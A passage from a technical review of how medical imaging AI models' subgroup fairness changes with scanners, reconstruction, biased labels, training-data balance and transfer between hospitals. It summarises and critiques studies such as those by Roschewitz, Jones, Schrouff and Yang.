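Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* rules out some simple explanations. A model given only the patient's body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55 for race, barely better than chance. The image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, a model given breast density and age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model given the images.

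Part of the racial signal in X-rays comes from how staff take and process them. In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Lotter found that acquisition parameters influence how models recognise race. In the same study, separate thresholds for each view reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis, where the model calls an ill patient healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* stresses this error because the patient then goes without treatment. Such thresholds require no information about race and do not change the order of scores within each view, so the part of the difference that they removed was a threshold gap.

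Comparing X-ray views does not isolate the effect of the machine, however, because patients imaged at the bedside are often sicker. Yayan (2026) also makes this point in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 NIH images. A cleaner experiment alters the image while keeping the patient the same.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reconstruction software, which cleans up noisy scans so that hospitals can use less radiation or scan faster. They added the noise of a lower dose to CheXpert X-rays and removed data from 501 brain tumour MRI exams to imitate faster scanning. Three kinds of network then restored the images, a standard one trained to minimise pixel errors and two generative ones. A classifier trained on the original X-rays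 scored the restored versions with its weights unchanged, so any change in its errors came from the images.

Across three noise levels, the classifier's mean AUROC for 12 findings varied by about 1%, although a standard measure of pixel quality fell by 9%. AUROC fell slightly more for harder findings. It dropped from 0.79 to 0.77 for lung lesions but stayed at 0.91 for consolidation.

Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the gap between groups as the largest difference in either sensitivity or false positive rate at one threshold. On the original images, this gap averaged 0.05 between the sexes, 0.07 between races and 0.17 between age groups. With restored images at the middle noise level, the median change in the gap was +24% for sex, +3% for race and −2% for age. Because the original sex gap was small, the 24% increase amounts to about one percentage point.

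Some changes were larger than the median, with the largest around five percentage points. On the X-rays, the sex gap grew significantly in eight of the 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction network and shrank significantly in none, whereas chance alone would produce about two significant changes in either direction. The age gap changed significantly in 12 combinations and shrank in eight of those. No change in the race gap was significant, but some racial groups were so small that the estimates were very uncertain.

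Wohlrapp and colleagues also retrained the reconstruction networks to treat groups more equally, without changing the classifier. The median increase in the sex gap fell from 24% to 11% when they showed the network every group equally often, and to 8% when they added a penalty for unequal error rates. They conclude that most of the bias arises in the classifier, so developers should try to correct it there first.

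This experiment isolates one step and uses simulated noise, which may leave out other ways that real low-dose machines differ. The group comparisons depend on a threshold. The stable AUROC suggests that reconstruction mainly shifted scores, but an average over all patients could hide slightly worse ranking of patients of one sex.

### Scores that drift with the scanner

Scanner changes can shift scores much more. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a network to detect breast cancer (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, 2023). They set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity (one minus the false positive rate) on mammograms from a Hologic scanner in the UK. They then applied it to images from three scanners it had not been trained on, an IMS Giotto in Hungary and Siemens and GE machines in the UK. The network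 ranked patients well on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

The shift badly hurt performance on the Hungarian scanner, where the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. The index was 0.599 on the Siemens machine and 0.644 on the GE machine, so the threshold there mainly traded one kind of error for the other. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of the hospital and its patients. In a stricter test, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened images from the Hologic scanner, as a software update might, and this alone abruptly changed the balance of errors.

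Their correction compares the distribution of scores on the new scanner with the distribution on the original one and maps each score to the one at the same percentile, so it needs no diagnoses from the new scanner. If 90% of patients score below 0.4 on the new machine and 90% scored below 0.6 on the old one, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.6. After this step, the Youden index on the Hungarian scanner rose to 0.651. On the other two scanners it stayed about the same, but sensitivity and specificity were close to equal again. Mammograms from about 250 women were enough for the correction. The mapping can repair gaps caused by the threshold, but it can't repair gaps in ranking because it keeps patients in the same order, which leaves the AUROC on each scanner unchanged.

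The method assumes that the disease is about equally common among patients imaged on each scanner. In the earlier example, where the model flags 53% of a hospital's patients instead of 38%, the correction would bring the share back to 38% whatever caused the increase. If bedside machines had raised every score, this would restore the original error rates. But if prevalence had risen to 55%, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 62%. Any attempt to align bedside with standing X-rays without labels risks the same error.

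Roschewitz and colleagues' label-free test, which separates prevalence changes from image changes, could catch some of these cases. With 500 images, or 250 exams for mammography, it identified a change in the mix of scanners in 89% of trials on average and a change in prevalence in 85%. When both had changed, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%. A hospital relying on it would therefore still sometimes apply the wrong correction.

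Results from screening programmes resemble those of these experiments. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting its results affect care. They had set the threshold with data from 2016. The AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, but at the two screening services that ran the sites, the system recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

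Changes in machines, patients and readers over the seven years could all have contributed. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, so the machine is one plausible cause. They found no notable differences between the system and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but some groups included very few cancers. The system also somewhat overstated risk for Asian women at thresholds beyond those the sites used.

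Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, examined 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that a commercial algorithm had scored from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. Age, breast density and medical history did not explain the difference. With a single threshold of 23, the algorithm caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens machines and 65.7% on the Philips ones. With a separate threshold for each device, it caught 87.8% and 77.1%.

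Each Swiss site had one device at a time, so a woman's chance of detection would have depended on where she went for screening. Blum and colleagues judge the algorithm poor on the Philips machines even with a threshold set for those machines, and some of the loss may come from worse ranking of cancer cases above cancer-free ones. But only 35 women imaged on those machines had cancer, and the 95% interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%. They also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance, which tends to overstate it.

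Neither this study nor the correction experiment reports results by patient group, so neither tests whether scanner drift causes gaps like the one in the bedside-machine example.

Other acquisition differences damage the model's ranking of patients. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative examples came from different hospitals. They used an image generator to remove the signs of COVID-19 from patients' X-rays while keeping features typical of the hospital, such as the markers that staff place on the film. The classifier still reported COVID-19. In a second test, they removed a collapsed lung but kept the chest drain used to treat it, and a classifier for collapsed lungs still reported one. Changing the threshold could not repair these models at a hospital where the markers or drains have no link to the disease.

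The generator used in the editing method learns the same associations from its training images, so it may delete the drain along with the disease. Pérez-García and colleagues prevent this by marking regions that must not change, which works only if the disease and the correlated feature occupy mostly separate parts of the image.

### Mislabelling one group on purpose

If annotators miss more cases in one group, the harm to that group depends on whether the model can recognise its members. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive this from the law of total probability. With x for the image, y for the label and a for the group, the relation that a model learns from training data is

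P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x).

The model's prediction for an image is thus an average of the groups' positive-label rates for that image, weighted by how likely the image is to come from each group. Suppose annotators randomly miss a quarter of the sick patients in group 1 and none in group 0, and one patient in each group has an image that implies a true 60% chance of disease. Such images are labeled positive 45% of the time in group 1 and 60% of the time in group 0. A model that can tell the groups apart learns both rates, so at a threshold of 0.50 it flags the patient in group 0 but not the one in group 1. If the groups are equally large and the model cannot tell them apart, it gives both patients a score of 0.525 and flags both.

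When the model distinguishes the groups, it wrongly clears group 1 patients whose true risk is between 50% and 67%, but no group 0 patients. When it does not, it wrongly clears patients in both groups whose true risk is between 50% and 57%. Comparing the groups would then show no gap, even though the labels are just as biased.

In this calculation, the errors multiply every score in group 1 by 0.75. This leaves the order of its patients unchanged, so the group's AUROC stays the same. Real annotators are more likely to miss subtle cases than a random quarter of cases, which may also change the order.

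Jones and colleagues relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and tested the resulting models on the original labels. They used skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with groups defined by sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven combinations. To measure how recognisable each group was, they trained separate networks to predict it. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in a set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in the Boston X-rays.

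Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUROC for predicting group membership was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to recognise. The other group had only one significant loss, for sex in the Boston X-rays. Jones and colleagues also froze the encoders and trained a new final layer to predict the group. Encoders trained on biased labels carried more group information when the groups were easier to recognise from the images. There was no significant relation for encoders trained on clean labels.

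The comparison confounds separability, the ease of telling groups apart, with image type and dataset size. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or retinal photographs. Small datasets also make a real loss harder to detect.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this flaw by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms. A network classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They defined some groups by the maker of the machine, which a network could identify with an AUROC of 1.00, and others as random thirds of the data, which it could not identify. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on validation images, using either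 the correct labels or equally biased ones.

The table gives sensitivity and false positive rate, both measured against the correct labels. Hologic machines took 89% of the images, GE machines 8% and Fujifilm machines 3%.

| Mislabelled group | Labels used to set the threshold | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.923 / 0.069 | 0.914 / 0.170 | 0.915 / 0.100 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 / 0.013 | 0.907 / 0.158 | 0.914 / 0.106 |
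| Hologic | Correct | 0.938 / 0.069 | 0.943 / 0.228 | 0.898 / 0.096 |
| Hologic | Biased | 0.844 / 0.015 | 0.828 / 0.080 | 0.518 / 0.012 |

When the Fujifilm images had wrong labels, sensitivity fell substantially only for those images. When a random third of the images had wrong labels, sensitivity in all three thirds stayed around 0.91 if the threshold was set using correct labels and fell to about 0.83 if it was set using biased ones. This contrast agrees with the theory of Jones and colleagues and cannot come from the type of image. However, a random third is also far larger than the Fujifilm group.

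The rates can also be used to check roughly whether mislabelling worsened the ranking of images within the Fujifilm group. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a sensitivity of 0.923 and a false positive rate of 0.069 imply that the means of dense and non-dense images lie 2.9 standard deviations apart. The rates after mislabelling, 0.750 and 0.013, imply the same distance. The Fujifilm scores therefore shifted down together, and the ranking within the group hardly changed. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled the GE images instead, the distance fell from 2.3 to 2.1 by the same calculation, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.93.

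The worst result came from setting the threshold on biased validation labels. With biased labels in the Hologic group, mislabelled images made up about a fifth of all images labelled as not dense. A 10% limit on apparent false positives therefore lets the model flag only about half of these mislabelled images, even if it makes no genuine false alarms. Hologic sensitivity fell to 0.518, compared with 0.898 for the same trained network with correct validation labels. A hospital that sets the threshold using its own biased labels can therefore cause most of the harm itself.

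Similar effects occur when a model outlines structures instead of classifying images. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that biased training outlines for one group worsened the model's boundaries mainly for that group if the images revealed group membership. Otherwise, performance fell overall. Training the model to hide group membership did no better than ordinary training and sometimes lowered the better-served group's performance.

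These experiments add errors to labels that the researchers assume are correct. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that certain groups may already be underdiagnosed in some of their datasets. Stanley and colleagues tested one error rate in one direction, on groups defined by machines instead of by race or sex. Hospitals may also differ in the criteria they apply to all patients. A model trained on pooled data could learn each hospital's labelling habits, since it can recognise the scanner. These experiments did not test such a model at a hospital whose labelling habits differ from those in the training data.

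### When balancing the groups matters

Developers often try to help a poorly served group by increasing its share of the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when this works. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset and fine-tuned it on sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. One task was to detect pleural effusion in the Boston X-rays, and others used skin images, online comments and handwritten digits.

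The results varied widely between groups. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained no X-rays from older patients or only those. On skin images, which came from several sources, the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source if it had seen no images from that source. Three common explanations did not predict which groups more data would help: how rare the group was in the first round of training, how badly the model initially performed on it, and how uneven its mix of sick and healthy cases was.

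Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of the training mix on each group's accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are in the model's features. Among patients with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between two groups in the probability that their features fall in any given region. The classifier's decisions depend only on the features, so under the theorem's assumptions its accuracy in each group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Retraining the final layer on a different mix of groups can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

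This limit is loose. In the digit experiment, ε was about 0.17 between low and high digits, which would allow accuracy to change by up to 34 points. It was about half that between red and green digits, which still allows up to about 17 points, although balancing by colour made almost no difference. The empirical evidence is stronger. Across the real datasets, groups whose features lay further apart responded more to a change in their share, including when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch. They then penalised the distance between groups during the first round of training. The distance fell by 13% and accuracy no longer depended on the mix, but that dependence had already been very small.

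They also fine-tuned two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and a version of RAD-DINO. Balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. As expected from the distances, the models' features separated views and procedures more than demographic groups. This measure differs from the separability that Jones and colleagues tested. A dedicated network can recognise race in a chest X-ray almost perfectly, yet patients of different races with the same diagnosis can lie close together in a disease model's features.

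The gains are small, and the test patients came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning data. Alloula and colleagues measured accuracy and prediction loss, which do not show whether balancing improved the model's ranking of patients or only shifted its scores. They also reduced race to white and non-white, so the result does not rule out an effect for a smaller group within either category. Biased labels also complicate the advice, because they can increase the distance between groups in the model's features. A developer who responds to a large distance by adding patients from the mislabelled group would then give the model more examples of the wrong labels.

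## Models moved from one hospital to another

In the controlled experiments, researchers changed the images, the labels or the mix of patients and kept everything else the same. When a finished model moves to another hospital, the machines, patients and labelling habits all change at once, so a subgroup gap that the developers measured or closed in their own data may be different there.

Many developers never test their models at another hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had contributed no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found gaps of more than five percentage points.

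### Testing which variables have changed

A model's subgroup gap is guaranteed to carry over to a new hospital only if, in the causal graph, the hospital has no direct effect on certain other variables. In 2022 Schrouff and colleagues designed a test for these effects, which requires labelled cases from both hospitals.

The researcher first draws a causal diagram. For a diagnosis from images, age and sex affect both the disease and the image, and the disease affects the image. The researcher then tests, for each variable, whether the hospital affects it directly. No other variable in the diagram affects age, so comparing patients' ages at the two hospitals is enough to test it.

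It is harder to test whether the hospital affects the disease directly, because a hospital with older patients will see more disease even if nothing else differs. Suppose 10% of people under 65 and 30% of older people have the disease at both hospitals. Older people make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so prevalence is 14% and 20%. To remove the effect of age, the researcher weights each patient by the inverse of their age group's share of patients at their own hospital. At the first hospital, younger patients get a weight of 1.25 and older ones a weight of 5, and at the second everybody gets 2. Both age groups now count equally at both hospitals, and the weighted prevalence is 20% at each. If a difference remained, the hospital would be affecting the disease by some route other than age, and the researcher would draw an arrow from the hospital to the disease.

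Real diagrams have several causes per variable, so counting groups soon becomes impractical. Schrouff and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict the hospital from the causes and turn its probabilities into weights, which they cap at 10 so that a few unusual patients cannot dominate. They compare the weighted averages with a t-test and repeat this on many random resamples. An image has too many pixels for this comparison, so they replace it with the scores that a model from the first hospital gives it. If images of the same disease in similar patients look alike at both hospitals, their scores will match too. Matching scores do not prove that the images are alike, because the scores may not reflect a real difference.

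Schrouff and colleagues tried the test on data where they knew which differences existed. When they compared the American skin cases with themselves, the test found a false difference in 2% to 8.5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. They then discarded cases so that the remaining acne patients were about ten years older. The test detected the changes in age and in acne and correctly found none in the images.

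### Skin photographs from the United States to Colombia

The first application was identifying skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The model chooses among 26 common conditions and "other". Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies on 12,024 adult cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They tested them on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

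| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The largest age gap was 1.05 points in the United States, 12.86 in Colombia and about 21 in Australia and New Zealand. Auditors who looked only at the American data would have judged the model fair by age. The gaps by sex and skin type changed little. Men and women stayed within 2.5 points of each other everywhere, and the largest difference between skin types was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, though there were few patients with the darkest skin.

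The Colombian data also included 544 children, while the training data had none. The model was right for 85.3% of the children, a higher share than for any adult group there. A model therefore does not always perform worst on patients outside the range of its training data.

According to the test, Colombia differed from the United States in every part of the diagram. The median age of patients was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the United States. Three of the 27 conditions differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex. The images also differed for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

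Older Colombians may have more often had conditions that the model classifies less accurately, but this cannot fully explain the age gap, because the relationship between age and accuracy also differed between countries within single conditions. For seborrhoeic keratosis, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States. These comparisons rest on few patients. An arrow from the hospital to the label in a causal diagram is also ambiguous, because it could represent a real difference in how common a condition is or a difference in how dermatologists name it.

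### A correction that made the gap worse

The second application used intensive care records, not images, and all the patients came from one Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in the general medical, surgical and trauma units to predict, from the first 24 hours of records, whether a patient would stay more than three days. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units.

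Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both the general and cardiac units, but the groups ranked differently. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was among the lowest in the general units and among the highest in the cardiac units.

The researchers then used data from the general units to adjust the model's predictions so that error rates were more equal across age groups. The accuracy gap fell from 7% to 0.8% in the general units but rose to 11.4% in the cardiac units, where the gap in equalised odds also rose from 0.05 to 0.16. This is plausibly because the correction favoured age groups for which the model performed badly in the general units, and it already performed well for some of those groups in the cardiac units.

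The test showed that the unit affected demographics, existing illnesses and treatments, but showed no significant direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the likely common cause is the reason for admission, which the model could not access. If a gap can reverse between wards in the same building, developers have little reason to expect a correction to keep working when a model is moved to another city.

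### Chest X-rays from Boston to five other collections

Yang and colleagues looked for the same problem in chest X-rays with a much larger set of models. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, all starting from ImageNet weights. The networks covered four labels: "no finding", cardiomegaly, effusion and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They also covered four ways of grouping patients: by age, by race, by sex, and by race and sex together. For each of the 16 pairs of label and grouping, the team used six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The outside test data came from CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, a set of 11,582 X-rays for detecting pneumothorax.

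In Boston, standard training left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups in the rate of missed disease. Several correction methods could close such gaps, and for cardiomegaly they removed a 20-point difference between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 with little loss of AUROC.

In all 16 pairs, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Gaps between subgroups were less consistent. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of race and sex, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 pairs had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive one below 0.5. Even a high correlation only means that the networks keep roughly the same order, and it would not change if every gap doubled.

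The outside data limit these comparisons. Only CheXpert records race, so the race results cover only one move, from Boston to Stanford. The age and sex results come from a test set that merges data from different hospitals, which can create apparent gaps, as Lotfinia and colleagues found for race. PadChest has a far larger share of very old patients than NIH, so part of an age gap in the merged set could reflect differences between the hospitals in Spain and Maryland.

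Yang and colleagues also tested a "no finding" network, whose false positives are missed illness, in the other direction, from CheXpert (Stanford) to MIMIC-CXR (Boston). At Stanford, the false positive rates of men and women differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues calculate the gap at a new hospital as the gap at the original hospital plus the difference between the changes in each group. In this example, nearly all of the new gap came from the change among women.

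This calculation identifies the group that lost most, but not the reason, which may partly be the threshold. Yang and colleagues describe choosing a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, and this threshold depends on prevalence. "No finding" applies to 10.0% of CheXpert images and 39.8% of MIMIC-CXR images. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, the F1-maximising threshold gives a false positive rate of about 6% when the label applies to 10% of patients and about 21% when it applies to 40%, although the images of the sick and the healthy have not changed. A rise in false positives in Boston would therefore be unsurprising. The unequal rise for men and women still needs an explanation, such as a different mix of views or illnesses.

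### Removing demographic information

Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the next hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among networks with nearly the best AUROC, using only data from the original hospital. They judged each rule by how much larger the chosen network's subgroup gap on outside data was than that of the fairest available network, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient grouping.

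Gaps at other hospitals were smaller, on average, when the researchers chose the network whose features carried the least information about the patient's group, rather than the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. They measured this information with a simple classifier on the frozen encoder, much as Jones and colleagues had done. At the training hospital, networks that encoded more group information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five pairs they highlight. Of the training methods, adversarial training gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals. In this method, a second network is trained to predict the group from the features, and the encoder is penalised when the prediction is correct.

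The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, imply more certainty than 42 overlapping settings can support. A rank test on two sets of 42 values cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁵, so the calculation presumably counted bootstrap resamples as separate observations. The average advantage may still be real, but the test does not show how often the rule would work at a new hospital.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) raises a theoretical objection. If the features have exactly the same distribution in every group, the model flags the same share of each group. When disease is more common in one group, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 20 percentage points for prevalences of 30% and 10%. Parikh and colleagues prefer to match the features across groups only among patients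 with the same diagnosis. This gives equalised odds, which a change in prevalence alone does not affect. But this matching can also erase real differences, for instance if one group's patients arrive with more severe disease.

The damage on CheXpert was milder than the theory might suggest. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women with each disease from the data, then trained networks to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) or cardiomegaly. The table shows the oedema results. The calibration gap is the difference between men and women in how far the average prediction is from the observed frequency of disease.

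| Training | AUROC for oedema | AUROC for predicting sex | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Features matched overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Features matched within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both kinds of matching reduced the gap in error rates with almost no loss of AUROC, which is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found, but calibration worsened. Parikh and colleagues attribute the smaller gap and preserved AUROC to incomplete removal of information about sex, since a classifier could still predict sex better than chance. Yang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Boston, where networks with smaller gaps in false positives for "no finding" had larger calibration gaps. A hospital that uses the scores as probabilities could therefore end up with a model that is less fair in its calibration.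 Parikh and colleagues tested their networks on data from the same hospital, so their X-ray results do not show whether the smaller error gap or the worse calibration would carry over to another hospital.

*MEDFAIR* (2022) compares standard training with ten methods for reducing bias, including adversarial ones, on ten datasets and more than 7,000 models. It tests transfer between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and between brain MRI scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla machines. No method was significantly better than standard training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups, either on data from the same source as the training set or after transfer. Some methods that ranked above standard training on same-source data ranked below it after transfer. SWAD, which averages network weights during training, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC in both settings,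 but its lead was not significant.

Both results could be right, because *MEDFAIR* compares ranking gaps while Yang and colleagues compare threshold gaps. *MEDFAIR* could also have missed a modest benefit, since it used two pairs of datasets, one of which contains only 110 scans from the stronger magnet.

Intensive care data suggest that adding hospitals to the training set does not reliably help. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), extra data from other hospitals or departments improved results for some patient groups and worsened them for others, because it also introduced new distribution shifts. Adding data worked best when combined with recalibrating the finished model.

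### Other recent transfers

Subgroup gaps sometimes follow the same pattern at a new hospital. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that detects weak pumping of the heart in ordinary chest CT scans. At a second centre, its AUROC was 0.762 on 8,110 pairs of CT and heart ultrasound examinations. It performed best for the same groups as at the original centre, including men and people aged 65 or over. According to *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a commercial detector of blood clots in the lungs performed fairly evenly by age and sex in routine use, although its performance differed significantly from the figures in its US regulatory clearance. There were too few patients from racial minorities to tell whether it performed equally well for them.

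*BenchX* (2026) tested tumour detectors on CT scans from Northern California. The detectors were less sensitive for men than for women and did worst on arterial scans, which are taken soon after the contrast agent is injected. F1 scores were higher for Asian patients than for Black or White patients, but F1 rises with tumour prevalence, which may explain part of the difference. *FairGen* (2026) used synthetic images to make training data more balanced. On three outside datasets, accuracy held up, while the fairness measures improved in some respects but not others.

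Comparing groups by age, sex and race may also miss the patients harmed most when a model is moved to a new hospital. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at outside hospitals by how closely they resembled the development data. At every hospital, the model did markedly worse for the dissimilar patients, which the usual single average did not show. Where there were few such patients, a hospital could use the model unchanged and flag those patients for separate attention.

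### Identifying a shift without new labels

A hospital that has just installed a model rarely has labels to compare, so it usually cannot run the test for arrows in the causal diagram. Roschewitz and colleagues' method needs only new images and up to 2,000 reference images from the developers' validation data.

The method compares the model's scores on the two sets by finding the largest difference between their cumulative distributions, separately for each disease class. It compares the features from the separate encoder using the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the average similarity between two images from the same set, added up over both sets, minus twice the average similarity between two images from different sets. Shuffling images between the sets shows how large this value gets by chance.

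If the method finds a difference, it resamples the reference set to match its estimated prevalence and compares again, which separates a change in prevalence from a change in the images. If the features still differ but scores that differed before resampling now agree, it reports both changes.

The choice of encoder strongly affected whether a shift was detected. When Roschewitz and colleagues lowered the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 44% to 25%, neither the diagnostic model's own encoder nor one trained on labelled photographs reliably detected the change, even with 1,000 images. Encoders trained without labels detected changes in the share of women in 85% of trials with 250 images, and one trained only on everyday photographs often did as well as one trained on X-rays. Features that carry the patient's sex are therefore useful for monitoring, even when developers don't want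 the diagnosis to depend on them.

Mixed changes were harder to recognise. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified a simultaneous change of scanner and prevalence in every trial on retinal photographs, but in 79% of trials on mammograms and 77% on PadChest X-rays.

One weakness of the method is that its prevalence estimate assumes the disease looks the same in both sets. In the earlier example, bedside machines add 0.5 to every score while prevalence stays at 30%. The scores resemble those of a hospital where 55% to 60% of patients are sick, so the estimate would fall in that range. After resampling, the features would still differ, but a comparison of 500 images would probably find no difference in scores. The method would wrongly indicate a rise in prevalence as well as a change in features. The scanner changes in the published tests were easier to handle because most of them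 barely moved the scores.

### What two hospitals cannot settle

Schrouff and colleagues showed that patients, labels and images all differed in Colombia, but not how much each difference contributed to the age gap. Any one or more of age mix, disease frequency, equipment and labelling can differ between two hospitals, which makes 15 possible combinations. Moving a model from one hospital to the other produces only one new gap, which is not enough to identify which combination caused it.

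The same observed change can have several causes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes this point about covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. For example, a hospital's X-ray patients may be older because the town is older, or because its doctors send younger patients for CT instead. In the second case, the young people who still get an X-ray may be healthier than young X-ray patients elsewhere, and weighting by age would not correct for that.

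Better records reveal some subgroup gaps but can miss others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a cardiomegaly model using CheXpert Plus, which has more than 80 recorded factors per image. An algorithm sorted 22,281 test images into 15 clusters by their features and the model's predictions. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across the recorded groups examined and from 10% to 98% across the clusters. Part of the spread across clusters comes from the sorting method, because sorting by prediction groups together patients whom the model flags. In the most extreme cluster, the model flagged almost everybody, sick or healthy.

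The clusters were most strongly associated with the X-ray view and with tubes and other devices, and only weakly with sex or race. Two clusters in which devices were the main known feature had sensitivities of 39% and 15%. No recorded factor explained the difference, although the first figure is uncertain by 18 points either way. When unrecorded factors differ between hospitals, researchers may attribute their effects to the factors they did record.

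Patients also do not end up at hospitals at random. *CIV-DG* (2026) addresses this with an instrumental variable, something that affects which hospital a patient attends but has no other link to the illness or the image after accounting for the patient's recorded characteristics. The method was more accurate and fairer than strong alternatives in tests on chest X-rays and tissue slides. It depends on a valid instrument, which is hard to find. Distance from home to the hospital is a natural candidate, but people who live near a large city hospital may be poorer or sicker than those who live further away.

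Another approach is to look for changes that leave most of a hospital the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) tests models across natural experiments such as weekdays versus weekends, when care differs but the building and equipment do not. In imaging, replacing a scanner is close to such an experiment, provided the hospital does not change its referral rules at the same time.

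Hospitals can compare their scanners by imaging the same test object, and can measure how much their labels disagree by having radiologists from the first hospital read a few hundred images from the second. The remaining differences would lie mainly in the patients. Finding out whether a disease is rarer or milder in one hospital's patients requires a diagnosis that does not rely on the image, such as a biopsy.

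## Theory of what pre-training can and cannot correct

Developers rarely know in advance how data from the next hospital will differ from their training data, so many start from a pre-trained encoder and hope it will handle most differences. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pre-training can help with inputs unlike anything in the training data, but they expect it to do little when the training data contain a misleading pattern, however large the pre-training dataset is.

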